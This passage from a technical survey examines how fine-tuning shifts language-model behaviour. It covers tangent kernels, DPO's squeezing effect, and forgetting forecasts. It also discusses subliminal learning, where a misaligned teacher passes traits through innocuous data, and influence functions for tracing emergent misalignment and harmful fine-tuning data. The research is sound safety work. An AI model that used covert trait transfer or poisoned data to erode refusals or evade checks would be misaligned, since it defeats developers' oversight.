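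The gradient of f in this model is the list of features, so the kernel with the maths problem is 2 for the bill and 1 for the burglary. At a learning rate of 0.5, f rises by 0.27 for the bill, which the model already answered. It rises by only 0.13 for the burglary, but that takes it from −0.10 to 0.03, and the model now complies. The two prompts share nothing except that both are requests. If f had started at −5 for the harmful prompt, the model would still have refused after the same update.

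Adam needs a different kernel. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, derived one for early training, when Adam's steps depend almost entirely on the gradient's signs. For a batch of one example, the change is

Δf(o) ≈ −η sign(e(u)) ∇f(o)·sign(∇f(u))

The size of the error no longer matters, so training on an example the model already answers almost perfectly can change its answers to other prompts as much as training on one it gets badly wrong. The kernel is also no longer symmetric, so training on the maths example can affect the burglary answer differently from how training on the burglary example affects the maths answer.

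### The decomposition for language models

A language model has one logit for each of V possible tokens, and the kernel becomes a V-by-V matrix that links every logit on one prompt to every logit on the other. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, write the change in the log-probabilities π of the next token as

Δ log π(o) ≈ −η A(o) K(o,u) G(u)

with a remainder of order η². G(u) is the model's predicted probabilities on the training example minus the target, which is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest. K(o,u) converts these errors into changes in the logits on the test prompt. A(o), which has nothing to do with LoRA's matrix A, converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities by subtracting their probability-weighted average. Raising every logit equally has no effect, for instance. A refusal margin is the difference between two logits, so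 the subtraction cancels and only K and G matter.

For longer answers, the contributions of all the training tokens add up. The kernel then also depends on the answers, so it can describe how learning one answer to a question affects a different answer to the same question. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on reducing unnecessary refusals, avoids this complication by analyzing only the first answer token, which is also the only answer token the refusal margin uses.

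Ren and Sutherland tested the account on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned on 5,000 examples and, every 25 updates, measured the log-probabilities of many possible answers to 500 of the training questions. The correct answers became steadily more likely. Paraphrases of them and random English sentences became slightly more likely at first, then less likely. Scrambled words became less likely throughout. The decomposition explains this pattern. Training on an answer also raises the probability of similar text through the kernel, but this effect weakens as the error G shrinks, while every gain for the correct answer takes probability from the others.

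During fine-tuning, the probability of one kind of wrong answer kept rising, namely the correct answer to a different question in the training set. The probability of similar answers from outside the training set did not keep rising, so the cause was training on the answer itself, which made it more probable for other questions too. Ren and Sutherland suggest that fine-tuning makes some hallucinations more common in this way, with the model answering one question using phrases or facts it learned for another. They call this explanation hypothetical, and the experiment measured the probability of fixed answers rather than how often the models invented facts.

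Similarity under the kernel can also differ from similarity in meaning. Training on a ChatGPT paraphrase of an answer raised the probability of other ChatGPT texts, regardless of subject, more than it raised the probability of the original answer. A person who judged the data by subject would miss this connection.

### The squeezing effect

Some training methods also make certain answers less likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. If people or other models wrote the pairs, the rejected answer is often one the model would hardly ever give. Making such an answer even less likely has a surprising side effect.

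Suppose a model has four possible opening tokens with probabilities of 80, 15, 4 and 1 percent, and that a training step can adjust their logits directly. A step of size η that pushes down the last token lowers its logit by η(1 − 0.01). It also raises every other token's logit by η times that token's probability, so the most likely token's logit rises most. With η = 1, the probabilities become 89, 8.7, 2.1 and 0.2 percent. The leading token gains nine percentage points, mostly from the two middle tokens, because the last token started at only 1 percent. If the step instead pushes down the leading token, the probabilities become 74, 20, 4.7 and 1.1 percent, and every other token gains.

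Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. For a simple softmax classifier, they prove that the rejected option's probability always falls and that the probability of the most likely remaining option always rises. In language models, they found that DPO lowered the probability of the preferred answer, the rejected answer and almost every other answer they tracked. But over eight epochs, the log-probability of the text made up of the model's most likely token at each position rose from −113 to −63.

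They then tested this explanation by making the rejected answers more likely before DPO, which should reduce the squeezing if it comes from pushing down unlikely answers. They did this by first fine-tuning a model on both the preferred and rejected answers, and the squeezing weakened. After four epochs of DPO, ChatGPT preferred this model's answers to those of a model trained the usual way 69 percent of the time, and Claude preferred them 60 percent of the time. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process both images and text, also traces the effect to "easy negatives", rejected answers that are already unlikely. DPO reduces their gradients, but often not by enough.

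The experiments did not measure refusals, but the mechanism suggests that training could make them more or less likely. If refusing is the model's likeliest response to a harmful request, lowering the probability of an unlikely harmful answer should strengthen the refusal. But if "Sure" is already the likeliest opening, lowering the probability of some other unlikely answer could make "Sure" even more likely, even when the preferred answer in the pair is a refusal. A forecaster therefore has to compute the direction of the change from the model's current probabilities, because the labels "preferred" and "rejected" don't determine it. There is a similar risk for honesty, since a model that usually guesses and rarely says "I don't know" could become more confident in its guesses after training meant only to discourage a third, unlikely answer.

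### When one kernel describes a whole run

All of this concerns a single step. Forecasting a whole run would be much easier if the kernel stayed the same throughout. A researcher could then compute it once and predict the errors after each step from the predicted errors after the previous one, without updating the network.

Malladi and colleagues set out two conditions for this: the output must change almost linearly with the weights, and the gradient ∇f must stay almost the same as before training. They proved that both hold for very wide networks when the task, phrased with a suitable prompt, is so close to pretraining that the model can nearly solve it already, because the weights then barely need to move.

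They tested this on RoBERTa-base, a small model that fills in missing words, using 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 training examples per class. On 12 tasks, a classifier built from the starting kernel performed about as well as fine-tuning, and eight of these tasks also met the two conditions consistently. On tasks where the kernel classifier came within about 3 points of fine-tuning with a natural prompt, it fell up to 16 points behind without one. On a task that sorted questions by type, where the prompt was only a colon, the kernel classifier reached 56 percent accuracy with 16 examples per class, compared with 80 percent for fine-tuning.

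The test for linearity was lenient. A task passed if the linearized model achieved at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, so a passing forecast could miss up to half of the change. That may be enough to explain why fine-tuning works with few examples, but it is a poor basis for predicting whether an attack success rate will stay below 10 percent.

Later work on larger models has mostly made weaker claims. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2025) show that fine-tuning becomes equivalent to learning with the tangent kernel when they add a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights. A developer could use such a penalty to make a run easier to forecast, but the result does not show that runs without the penalty are linear.

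Ren and Sutherland allow the kernel to change and assume only that its relative strengths stay fairly stable, so that the prompts an example affects most early in training are also the ones it affects most later. They confirmed this in a small classifier of handwritten digits, where the ranking settled even though the size of the kernel kept changing. Calculating the kernel for language models took too much computation, so they estimated its strength from the changes in probability that training had produced. The estimate supports their explanation of what happened during training, but a forecaster can't make it before training because those changes haven't occurred.

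Sudden failures like the collapse that Wang and colleagues saw in Qwen3-8B could happen even if the kernel stayed fixed. If a refusal margin shrinks by the same amount at every step, the model's behavior still changes abruptly when the margin reaches zero.

### Forecasting what a model will forget

Jin and Ren (2024), in *What Will My Model Forget?*, used kernels to make predictions about individual prompts. They corrected a model's wrong answer to one question by training it briefly on that question alone, then checked its answers to 3,600 examples from 36 older tasks. They wanted to predict which previously correct answers would become wrong. Only 1 to 10 percent did.

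One case closely resembles the burglary example. Correcting the answer Google's FLAN-T5 model gave to a question about public relations also changed its answer on whether two questions about losing weight were duplicates. On the public relations question, the correction lowered the logits of "not" and "duplicates" by 3.4 and 3.8, which did no harm because neither word had any real chance of being the answer. On the weight-loss question, the same logits fell by only 0.26 and 0.40, but "duplicates" had led "not" by just 0.07, so its larger drop put "not" ahead.

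The kernel explains why the changes carry over. Both sets of logits respond to the same training error, and eliminating the error from the two equations gives

Δf(o) ≈ K(o,u) K(u,u)⁻¹ Δf(u)

Computing the full kernel takes a separate backward pass for every token of the answer and every word in the vocabulary, so Jin and Ren tried substitutes that need less computation. The "fixed logit" forecaster uses the similarity of the two examples' final-layer activations, which gives the exact kernel if training changes only the model's output layer. The "trainable logit" forecaster learns a similarity measure from earlier corrections and their effects. Both need Δf(u), the logit changes on the corrected question, so they can predict only after the update.

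The representation-based forecaster learns a vector for each example instead of predicting logits. It converts the dot product of two vectors into a probability that correcting the model's answer to one example will make it forget the other. It also adds a term for how often earlier corrections made the model forget that other example. It needs only the two examples, so it can make a prediction before the update. A simple baseline does not use the new question and always predicts that the model will forget the examples it forgot most often before.

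The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of predicted cases that were right with the share of forgotten examples that the forecaster caught. A perfect score is 100.

| Model and weights trained | Baseline | Fixed logit | Trainable logit | Representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART0 (0.4B), output layer | 63.0 | 69.6 | 73.4 | 79.3 |
| BART0 (0.4B), all weights | 55.8 | 43.3 | 57.2 | 67.2 |
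| FLAN-T5 (0.8B), output layer | 60.0 | 68.4 | 61.1 | 67.8 |
| FLAN-T5 (0.8B), LoRA | 43.9 | 19.5 | 36.5 | 48.7 |
| FLAN-T5 (0.8B), all weights | 48.4 | 12.7 | 40.9 | 51.5 |
| FLAN-T5 (3B), LoRA | 41.4 | 17.5 | 31.4 | 43.0 |

The fixed logit forecaster did well on the two smaller models when its kernel was exact, but poorly once training reached the deeper layers. Even with the exact kernel it made errors, partly because each correction took 100 steps. The representation-based forecaster beat the baseline everywhere, but by only 1.6 points on the largest model. On that model, it mostly predicted which examples are easy to forget regardless of what the model learns next. Refusals with small margins may also be easy to forget, although Jin and Ren did not test refusals.

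Forecasts also became less accurate when the corrections came from new kinds of task. The representation-based score for BART0 fell from 75 to about 50, compared with 46 for the baseline. Without the term for past forgetting, the representation-based score was 35.

Such forecasts were still useful for choosing which old examples to mix into the training. Correcting a series of errors in the 3-billion-parameter FLAN-T5 made it get 4.4 percent of its earlier correct answers wrong. Mixing in random old examples reduced this to 1.9 percent, and mixing in examples chosen with the representation-based forecaster reduced it to 0.14 percent. A developer could similarly forecast which refusals a dataset is likely to undo and add those to the training data.

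### Subliminal learning

Subliminal learning is an extreme case of influence between unrelated prompts. In 2025, Cloud and co-authors introduced experiments in which a "teacher" model with some trait writes training data unrelated to the trait, and a "student" model picks up the trait from the data. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) describes a standard version, in which researchers tell the teacher "You love owls" and have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They then fine-tune the student on the teacher's numbers and ask for its favorite animal. If the trait has transferred, the student is more likely to answer "owl" than it was before fine-tuning. The safety concern is that a misaligned teacher could pass on its misalignment through data that look harmless.

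Cloud and co-authors also proved a theorem about why this can happen. It assumes that the teacher and student start from the same weights, that the teacher acquires its trait in one small gradient step, and that the student takes one small step towards copying the teacher's outputs. For models with a single output, the tangent kernel gives a short version of the argument.

Let o be the question about animals and u a request for numbers. When the teacher trains on o, its output there changes by −ηK(o,o)e(o), and its output on the number request shifts slightly too, by −ηK(u,o)e(o). The student now trains on u to match the teacher. Its error is its own output minus the teacher's, which is ηK(u,o)e(o). Its step therefore changes its answer about animals by

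Δf(o) ≈ −η K(o,u) × η K(u,o) e(o) = −η² K(o,u)² e(o)

The influence passes through the same kernel twice, once from animals to numbers and once back, so its effect depends on the square of the kernel value. Since a square cannot be negative, the student's answer moves in the same direction as the teacher's or not at all. This holds whether the connection between owls and numbers is positive or negative, and even if it makes no sense to a person. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) extends the kernel argument to models with many outputs. It shows that, in weight space, the student's step never points away from the teacher's, and points partly along it whenever the teacher's change affects the outputs that the student copies.

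The argument only requires the trait to make some numbers slightly more or less frequent. A student that learns the new frequencies moves its weights partly in the teacher's direction, even if none of the numbers refer to owls.

The theorem guarantees the direction of the student's shift but not its size. With η = 0.1, e(o) = −1, K(o,o) = 2 and K(o,u) = −0.5, the teacher's answer moves by 0.2 and the student's by only 0.0025. The guarantee also requires the student and teacher to start from the same weights. In a student with different weights, the kernel between numbers and animals might be +0.5 instead of −0.5. Copying the same shift would then move its answer by −0.0025, away from the trait.

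Real training takes many steps, which the theorem does not cover. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that the student follows the teacher only while the student's gradients stay similar to those at the start. As the teacher moves further from the shared weights, the teacher's signal at first becomes clearer, but the student can then recover less of the teacher's change.

*Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) uses a small image classifier with ten outputs for recognizing digits and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. A teacher network learns to recognize digits. A student network, which starts from the same weights, learns only to copy the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise, and the researchers then test whether it can recognize digits. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) followed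 a similar experiment step by step over 100 random seeds. The student acquired the teacher's ability, and the paper attributes this to gradients that stayed aligned beyond the first step.

The effect is less reliable in language models. *Subliminal Steering* found meaningful transfer from prompted teachers in only one of four models, and none for more complex traits such as the belief that AI is superior to humans. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students can also pick up traits related to the teacher's.

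Transfer also depends on the training method. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared under full fine-tuning. It also depended on whether the test used the same context as training, such as the same system prompt. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, agree that transfer is typically absent under full fine-tuning, but they produced strong transfer by either using LoRA or adding explicit penalties, and found that more data strengthened it. They suggest that constraints on training favor simple solutions, which happen to carry the trait.

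These results are hard to explain with a fixed kernel. Malladi and colleagues proved that, if SGD training follows a fixed kernel, LoRA with a large enough rank has nearly the same kernel as full fine-tuning, so the two methods should transfer a trait about equally well. Either the ranks in these experiments were too low for the theorem to apply, or the runs did not meet its other assumptions. Either way, a forecast of subliminal transfer needs to account for the training method as well as the data and the starting weights.

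In subliminal learning, a list of numbers generated by a teacher model can pass a trait to a student that shares the teacher's starting weights but have no effect on another model, so a forecast based only on the text can't be right for both. A gradient-based forecast uses the student's weights and could in principle detect the influence, but the forecaster has to choose which trait to test for. A safety gradient computed from harmful requests might miss an unexpected trait, such as a fondness for owls.

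*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes a way to find a trait without knowing what it is. The researchers have one teacher model generate several datasets, fine-tune a separate copy of the same base model on each, and compare the resulting weight changes. The skills in the datasets differ, so they should affect the copies to different degrees, while a trait present in everything the teacher writes should shift all the copies' weights in much the same direction. The method requires the training runs, so it can detect a trait only after fine-tuning and can't forecast it.

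Because of the shared-weights condition, developers benefit from knowing which model wrote the training text, information that the text itself does not contain. The theorem gives no reason to expect transfer from a teacher with unrelated weights, but it does apply to the common practice of training a model on text from another version of the same model.

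## Influence functions: estimating an example's effect with inverse curvature

A dot product of gradients estimates the effect of one training step. Over a full run, updates from other examples change the same weights and can undo much of that effect. Influence functions estimate how much of an example's effect remains once training has converged. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s to measure how strongly a single observation affects a fitted model, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied them to deep learning in 2017.

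### Deriving the formula

Suppose training has found the weights w* that minimize the average loss L over N examples, so the gradient of L is zero there. Now let training count one example z slightly more than the others, by an extra amount ε. It then minimizes L(w) + ε ℓ(z, w), where ℓ is the loss on z, and the new optimum w(ε) satisfies

∇L(w(ε)) + ε ∇ℓ(z, w(ε)) = 0

Differentiating this equation with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

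H (dw/dε) + g(z) = 0, and therefore dw/dε = −H⁻¹ g(z)

Here g(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, and H is the Hessian of the average training loss (in the expansion of the safety score, H was the Hessian of the score itself). By the chain rule, any smooth measure of behavior φ changes at the rate

dφ/dε = −∇φ·H⁻¹ g(z)

This rate is the influence of z on φ. If φ is a safety score, ∇φ is the safety gradient. Removing z from the data means setting ε to −1/N, so the predicted change is −1/N times the influence. If H were the identity matrix, the formula would reduce to the dot product used in the first-order forecast.

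The inverse Hessian can reverse the predicted effect of an example, as a case with two weights shows. Suppose the safety gradient is (3, −1), the gradient of z is (2, 4), and the training loss has curvature 10 along the first weight and 0.5 along the second. The plain dot product is 6 − 4 = 2, so an SGD step on z lowers safety. The inverse Hessian divides each entry of z's gradient by the curvature, giving (0.2, 8). The dot product becomes 0.6 − 8 = −7.4 and the influence is +7.4, so increasing z's share of the training loss would make the trained model safer. With 1,000 training examples, removing z would lower the safety score by 0.0074.

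The sign flips because moving the first weight steeply raises the loss on the rest of the training data, so further training soon reverses the move. Moving the second weight barely raises that loss, and z's helpful effect comes through this weight. In a real network, the curvature also links the weights to one another, so the division is done along the Hessian's eigenvectors instead of along single weights.

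### Failed assumptions and damping

The derivation assumes that training has reached an optimum, that there is only one, and that the loss curves upward in every direction around it. Neural networks usually violate all three. Developers tend to stop training before the gradient reaches zero. A language model has far more weights than a fine-tuning set has examples, so many settings of the weights fit the data equally well. The loss is flat between them, so the formula divides by zero. Where the curvature is negative, the formula gives an effect of the wrong sign.

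The derivation describes a model that has finished learning from the data, so it applies even less well to a forecast made before fine-tuning. At that point the model has not trained on the fine-tuning data, and its weights cannot be an optimum of the fine-tuning loss, or there would be nothing to learn.

The usual repair has two parts. Researchers replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which leaves out the terms that can make curvature negative. For the usual language-model loss it equals the Fisher information matrix, which also has a use in measuring safety damage directly. They then add a constant λ to the curvature in every direction, which they call damping:

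influence = −∇φ·(H + λI)⁻¹ g(z)

Damping prevents division by zero, but it also changes the estimated influence. In the two-weight example, setting λ = 1 reduces the influence from 7.4 to 2.1. The influence is zero at λ = 18.5, and for any larger λ it has the same sign as the plain first-order forecast. The choice of λ can therefore determine whether an example appears to help or harm safety.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, examined why influence estimates for neural networks agree so poorly with actual retraining. They traced the disagreement to five sources. Retraining starts from fresh weights, while the formula starts from the trained ones. Damping keeps the weights close to their trained values. A model that hasn't finished training would change with further training even if no example were removed. The last two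 sources are the errors from extrapolating linearly and from inverting the curvature matrix only approximately. Across their tasks, which included a small transformer language model, these two errors were much smaller than the differences from the other three sources.

Bae and colleagues concluded that the formula is accurate for a different quantity, which they named the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). One computes it directly by raising the trained model's loss on z while penalizing changes in its predictions on the training data and movement of its weights. They deleted 20 examples, one at a time, from the training data of five image classifiers. The correlation between influence estimates and the measured change in test loss was between −0.55 and 0.45 for retraining from scratch, and between −0.28 and 0.51 for continued training from the old weights. For the PBRF, it was between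 0.81 and 0.99.

This supports using the formula to find influential or mislabeled examples. It gives less support for forecasting, because a developer wants to predict a real training run, which has no penalty that holds every other prediction in place. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, also cautions that influence scores need not predict the size of retraining's effect, and that they may miss redundancy, where an effect disappears only if a whole group of similar examples is removed.

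### EK-FAC and large language models

Even a well-behaved Hessian is too big to store for a large model. Its block for a single 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has about 280 trillion entries.

K-FAC, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, exploits the way a layer's gradient arises. For a single token, the gradient of a weight matrix is the product of two vectors: the layer's input and the gradient arriving at its output. K-FAC treats the two as statistically independent. It then needs only the average product of the inputs with themselves, P, and the same average for the output gradients, Q. To apply the inverse curvature to a gradient matrix G, it computes

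Q⁻¹ G P⁻¹

P and Q together hold about 34 million numbers. EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, keeps the eigenvectors of P and Q but remeasures the curvature along each pair of eigenvectors using another pass over the data. It rotates G into those directions, divides each entry by the measured curvature plus λ, and rotates the result back. In their usual form, both methods ignore interactions between layers.

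*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied this approach to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest models it had been applied to before were vision models with 300 million parameters. The paper's estimates were about as good as those of much slower iterative methods. It showed that the computation is possible at scale, but did not establish what a high score means.

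Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Under the Influence*. They trained one small model with all the texts that had a certain property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, and one with none of them, to confirm that the model had learned the property from those texts. They then checked whether influence scores picked out the same texts. The top-scoring texts were relevant on average but did not always have the property. Similarly, a training example could score high for a harmful answer because it shares the answer's format or topic.

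### Following the training path

The derivation assumes an optimum, but a researcher can drop that assumption by tracking how an example's effect changes during training. If a step on z shifts the weights, each later SGD step multiplies the shift by (I − ηH), so the shift shrinks faster in directions with higher curvature. With a learning rate η of 0.01, the shift in a direction with curvature 10 shrinks by 10 percent per step and is practically gone after 100 steps. In a direction with curvature 0.5, it shrinks by half a percent per step, and 61 percent remains after 100 steps.

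Multiplying these factors through every step takes a great deal of memory, because it needs the weights at each one. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, cut this down with a method called SOURCE. It divides the run into a few segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each. For a segment of K steps, the effect along a direction of curvature σ is then proportional to

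(1 − exp(−ηKσ)) / σ

In steep directions this is close to 1/σ, as in the influence formula. In flat directions it is close to ηK, which is the same for every direction, as in the plain dot product. The expression behaves much like 1/(σ + λ) with λ = 1/(ηK), so shorter runs correspond to heavier damping.

In the two-weight example, which forecast is right depends on the length of the run. If gradients and curvature stay constant and the learning rate is 0.0001, extra emphasis on z lowers safety for about the first 930 steps and raises it afterwards. The plain dot product therefore gives the right sign for a shorter run, and the influence formula gives it for a longer one. Many fine-tuning runs last only a few hundred steps, so inverse curvature may add little to forecasts for them.

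Researchers usually test these methods with the linear datamodeling score (LDS). They remove random subsets of the training data, retrain without each one, and compute the rank correlation between the predicted and measured changes. The predicted change for a subset is the sum of its examples' scores. Bae, Lin and colleagues found that SOURCE generally scored higher than EK-FAC influence functions and other methods, especially for models that had not converged or had been trained in two stages. Fine-tuning a model after safety alignment is also multi-stage training, but the largest model they tested had only 120 million parameters. With six saved checkpoints, SOURCE takes about six times as much compute as EK-FAC influence functions.

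*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) backpropagates through the entire training run instead of approximating its path. This gives the exact derivative of a final measurement with respect to the weight given to each training example, called a metagradient. To avoid storing every intermediate state, *MAGIC* uses REPLAY, an algorithm from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025). REPLAY saves the state at the start of each of a few segments of the run and repeats parts of the training to recover the other states, so the training must be exactly repeatable.

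Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small Google language model, with LoRA on instruction data that included Dolly. When they removed a random 1 percent of the data, MAGIC's predictions of test loss had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the results of retraining, while EK-FAC and another popular approximation, TRAK, did no better than chance. MAGIC's predictions were also close in absolute size, but those of the other two methods had the wrong order of magnitude. MAGIC became less accurate as the removed share grew towards 20 percent, because its predictions are still linear in the weight given to each example.

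MAGIC takes three to five times as much compute as the training run for each measurement. But Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* that one backward pass can handle any weighted sum of measurements, so the refusal margin averaged over 100 harmful requests needs only one pass. Their own methods estimate the influence on many separate test examples with fewer passes than there are examples.

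The method can fail on longer runs. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic. The metagradient of an 86-million-parameter model grew by 0.4 to 0.5 percent with each step back through training. Over 30,518 steps, that compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰, and 45 percent of the scores overflowed. Clipping the metagradient kept the scores finite, but they were almost useless, with an LDS of 0.17 to 0.22. Over windows of 100 steps, the LDS for a 152-million-parameter model was between 0.86 and 0.99.

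A dot product of gradients at a single checkpoint had an LDS near zero on the same removed subsets. This suggests that first-order forecasts may be unreliable even over windows this short. But the result may not carry over to safety behavior after fine-tuning, because a model learning arithmetic from scratch probably changes faster than a pretrained model being fine-tuned, and the test measured loss on arithmetic, not refusals.

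MAGIC needs a completed run, so a developer cannot use it to forecast whether a first fine-tuning run will damage safety, but can use it to forecast a second. If the first run damaged the model, the developer can use a metagradient to predict how safe the model would have been without a particular small subset of the data, provided the second run repeats the first one's random choices. Lee and colleagues found that one run's rankings of individual blocks of text had almost no correlation with those from a run with a different seed, batch size or optimizer.

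### Which bad advice causes misalignment

The most direct test of influence functions on a safety property concerns emergent misalignment. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (September 2026) at EleutherAI, an AI research group, asked whether all harmful examples contribute equally to it. They used LoRA to fine-tune OLMo 3 7B, an open language model, for one pass over 5,900 examples of bad career advice, and did the same with bad advice about cars and education.

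To measure misalignment, the researchers collected ten answers to each of 44 questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world or how to put out a pan of burning oil. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 9, and the researchers counted answers that scored below 3 as misaligned. Over 95 percent of OLMo's answers were aligned before fine-tuning, but about 45 percent were misaligned after training on the career advice.

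Like ASR, the misalignment rate is hard to differentiate, so Paulo and colleagues built a substitute from the misaligned model's own answers:

∇φ ≈ sum of (r − r̄) ∇log p(answer)

Here r is an answer's alignment score, r̄ is the average score of the ten answers to the same question, and p is the probability that the model gives the answer. If five answers score 9 and five score 1, the average is 5, so the aligned answers get a weight of +4 and the misaligned ones −4. Features common to all ten, such as being in English or giving advice, largely cancel out, so the gradient mostly reflects what distinguishes aligned answers from misaligned ones.

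They combined this behavior gradient with each training example's gradient, either using EK-FAC or taking the cosine between the two gradients without curvature. To test the scores, they removed part of the data and retrained 12 times for each filter, with four random initializations and three orderings of the data.

Removing a random fifth of the career advice hardly changed the misalignment rate. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it from 45 to about 40 percent, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55 percent. Repeating some of the remaining examples, to keep the number of updates the same, made almost no difference. EK-FAC did only slightly better than the cosine.

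When the researchers trained on separate tenths of the data, the most influential tenth gave a misalignment rate about 20 points above that of a random tenth, and the least influential tenth gave a rate about 20 points below it. The rates in between roughly followed the ranking. Models trained only on low-scoring advice still became misaligned. Training on the least influential fifth also produced less bad advice within the original subject, slightly under 80 percent compared with about 95, so the scores may partly measure how strongly an example teaches the narrow task.

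As a baseline that doesn't use the model's weights, they used WildGuard, a classifier of harmful text. Removing the fifth of the data it rated most harmful did not significantly change the misalignment rate, and removing the fifth it rated least harmful raised the rate only to about 47 percent. But when they trained on selected tenths instead, WildGuard also ordered the data correctly, with a somewhat weaker effect.

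Identifying harmful examples is a different task from predicting which examples will increase misalignment, as results on a mixture of half good and half bad advice show. WildGuard told the two kinds of advice apart almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. EK-FAC reached 0.917. Yet removing the examples that EK-FAC ranked highest reduced misalignment slightly more than filtering with WildGuard did, even though WildGuard's filter removed more of the bad advice.

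Reading the examples only partly explains why some are more influential than others. Much of the most influential advice is confidently absurd, such as telling a mobile developer who wants to move into research to wait for an invitation to lead a team at NASA. The least influential advice is often just poor, such as recommending a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. Overconfidence and wrongness correlated moderately with influence, but filtering on ratings of such qualities had a smaller effect than filtering on influence.

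All ten other models in the study, from the Qwen and Llama families, also became less misaligned when the most influential fifth of their training data was removed than when the least influential fifth was. The influence rankings did not match closely across models. On the car advice dataset, most pairs of models had rank correlations between 0.3 and 0.6, and on the other two datasets some correlations were negative. Filtering OLMo's data with another model's influence scores generally worked less well than using OLMo's own.

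Scores from different seeds of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, whereas Lee and colleagues found correlations near zero. The shared pretrained weights may explain much of this difference, since Lee and colleagues trained their models from scratch. The scoring methods also differ, because a metagradient, unlike a gradient comparison at the final weights, depends on every detail of one run.

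### What a forecast would need

Paulo and colleagues explained a change that had already happened. Their behavior gradient requires answers from the misaligned model, and they also took the training gradients at that model's final weights. A forecaster would have to replace both the answers and the gradients with something available at the starting weights.

The behavior gradient is the hardest to replace. Before fine-tuning, nearly all of OLMo's answers are aligned, so the ten answers to most questions would have similar scores, and r − r̄ would be close to zero or mostly noise. The forecaster could instead use a fixed set of aligned and misaligned answers from people or from another model, and compute the gradient of their log-probabilities at the starting weights. Reddy and colleagues did this with unsafe answers when they filtered Tulu 3. The forecaster could also replace the written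 answers with a direction in the model's activations, as Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) do in *Concept Influence*.

The training gradients and the curvature also need to be computed at the starting weights, with damping suited to the planned length of the run. Under LoRA, the scores would usually depend on the matrix B alone, since the first step changes only B.

The same test could then be used to check the forecast. If removing the fifth of the examples with the highest scores at the starting weights also lowered the rate from 45 to about 40 percent over 12 retrainings, a useful ranking would be available before any training. The method would still forecast only how the examples rank. To forecast the rate itself, it would have to predict 45 percent for the full dataset, or at least the five-point drop, and the study attempted neither.

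### The dispute over large models

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Li, Zhao and colleagues concluded that influence functions mostly do not work. They fine-tuned chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B with LoRA on 20 harmful examples mixed with harmless ones from Alpaca. They then took harmful answers from the fine-tuned models and checked whether the training example with the highest estimated influence on each answer was one of the 20.

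With equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, the methods were right 82 to 95 percent of the time. When only 8 percent of the data were harmful, a random choice would have been right 8 percent of the time. Accuracy on Llama then fell to 0.1 percent for a plain gradient dot product, 0.3 percent for LiSSA, which approximates the inverse Hessian iteratively, and 7.3 percent for DataInf, which uses a faster approximation designed for LoRA. On Mistral, the three methods scored between 10 and 21 percent.

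A result far below chance suggests a systematic preference for harmless examples. Large gradients are one possible cause, as they were when Wang and colleagues scored short answers without normalization. Paulo and colleagues used cosine similarity, which avoids this problem, and contrasted good answers with bad ones instead of starting from a single harmful answer.

Li and colleagues offer three explanations for the failure, one of which is that damping outweighs the curvature. They argue that if the Hessian has low rank, the damped inverse is close to I/λ, and the formula becomes a dot product. Low rank alone does not imply this, because the damped inverse along a direction of curvature σ is 1/(σ + λ), which is close to 1/λ only if σ is much smaller than λ. A low-rank Hessian has few directions where the damped inverse differs from 1/λ, but the training gradients may lie mostly in those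 directions. Still, EK-FAC's small advantage over the cosine in the EleutherAI study fits Li and colleagues' observation that curvature often adds little.

They also found that the accuracy of influence scores was unstable during fine-tuning, which makes it hard to choose which weights to compute them at.

Their most basic objection is that influence functions measure changes in the weights, which need not match changes in behavior. Harmless and harmful fine-tuning both moved Llama's weights a distance of 0.13, but the harmless fine-tuning changed the attack success rate by 0.2 points and the harmful fine-tuning changed it by 90.7. Distance is therefore a poor guide to behavior, but this doesn't count against the influence formula, which also depends on direction because it multiplies the change in the weights by the gradient of the behavior. MAGIC provides further evidence against the objection,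 since it also measures an example's influence through the weights and predicted the results of retraining Gemma-2B almost perfectly.

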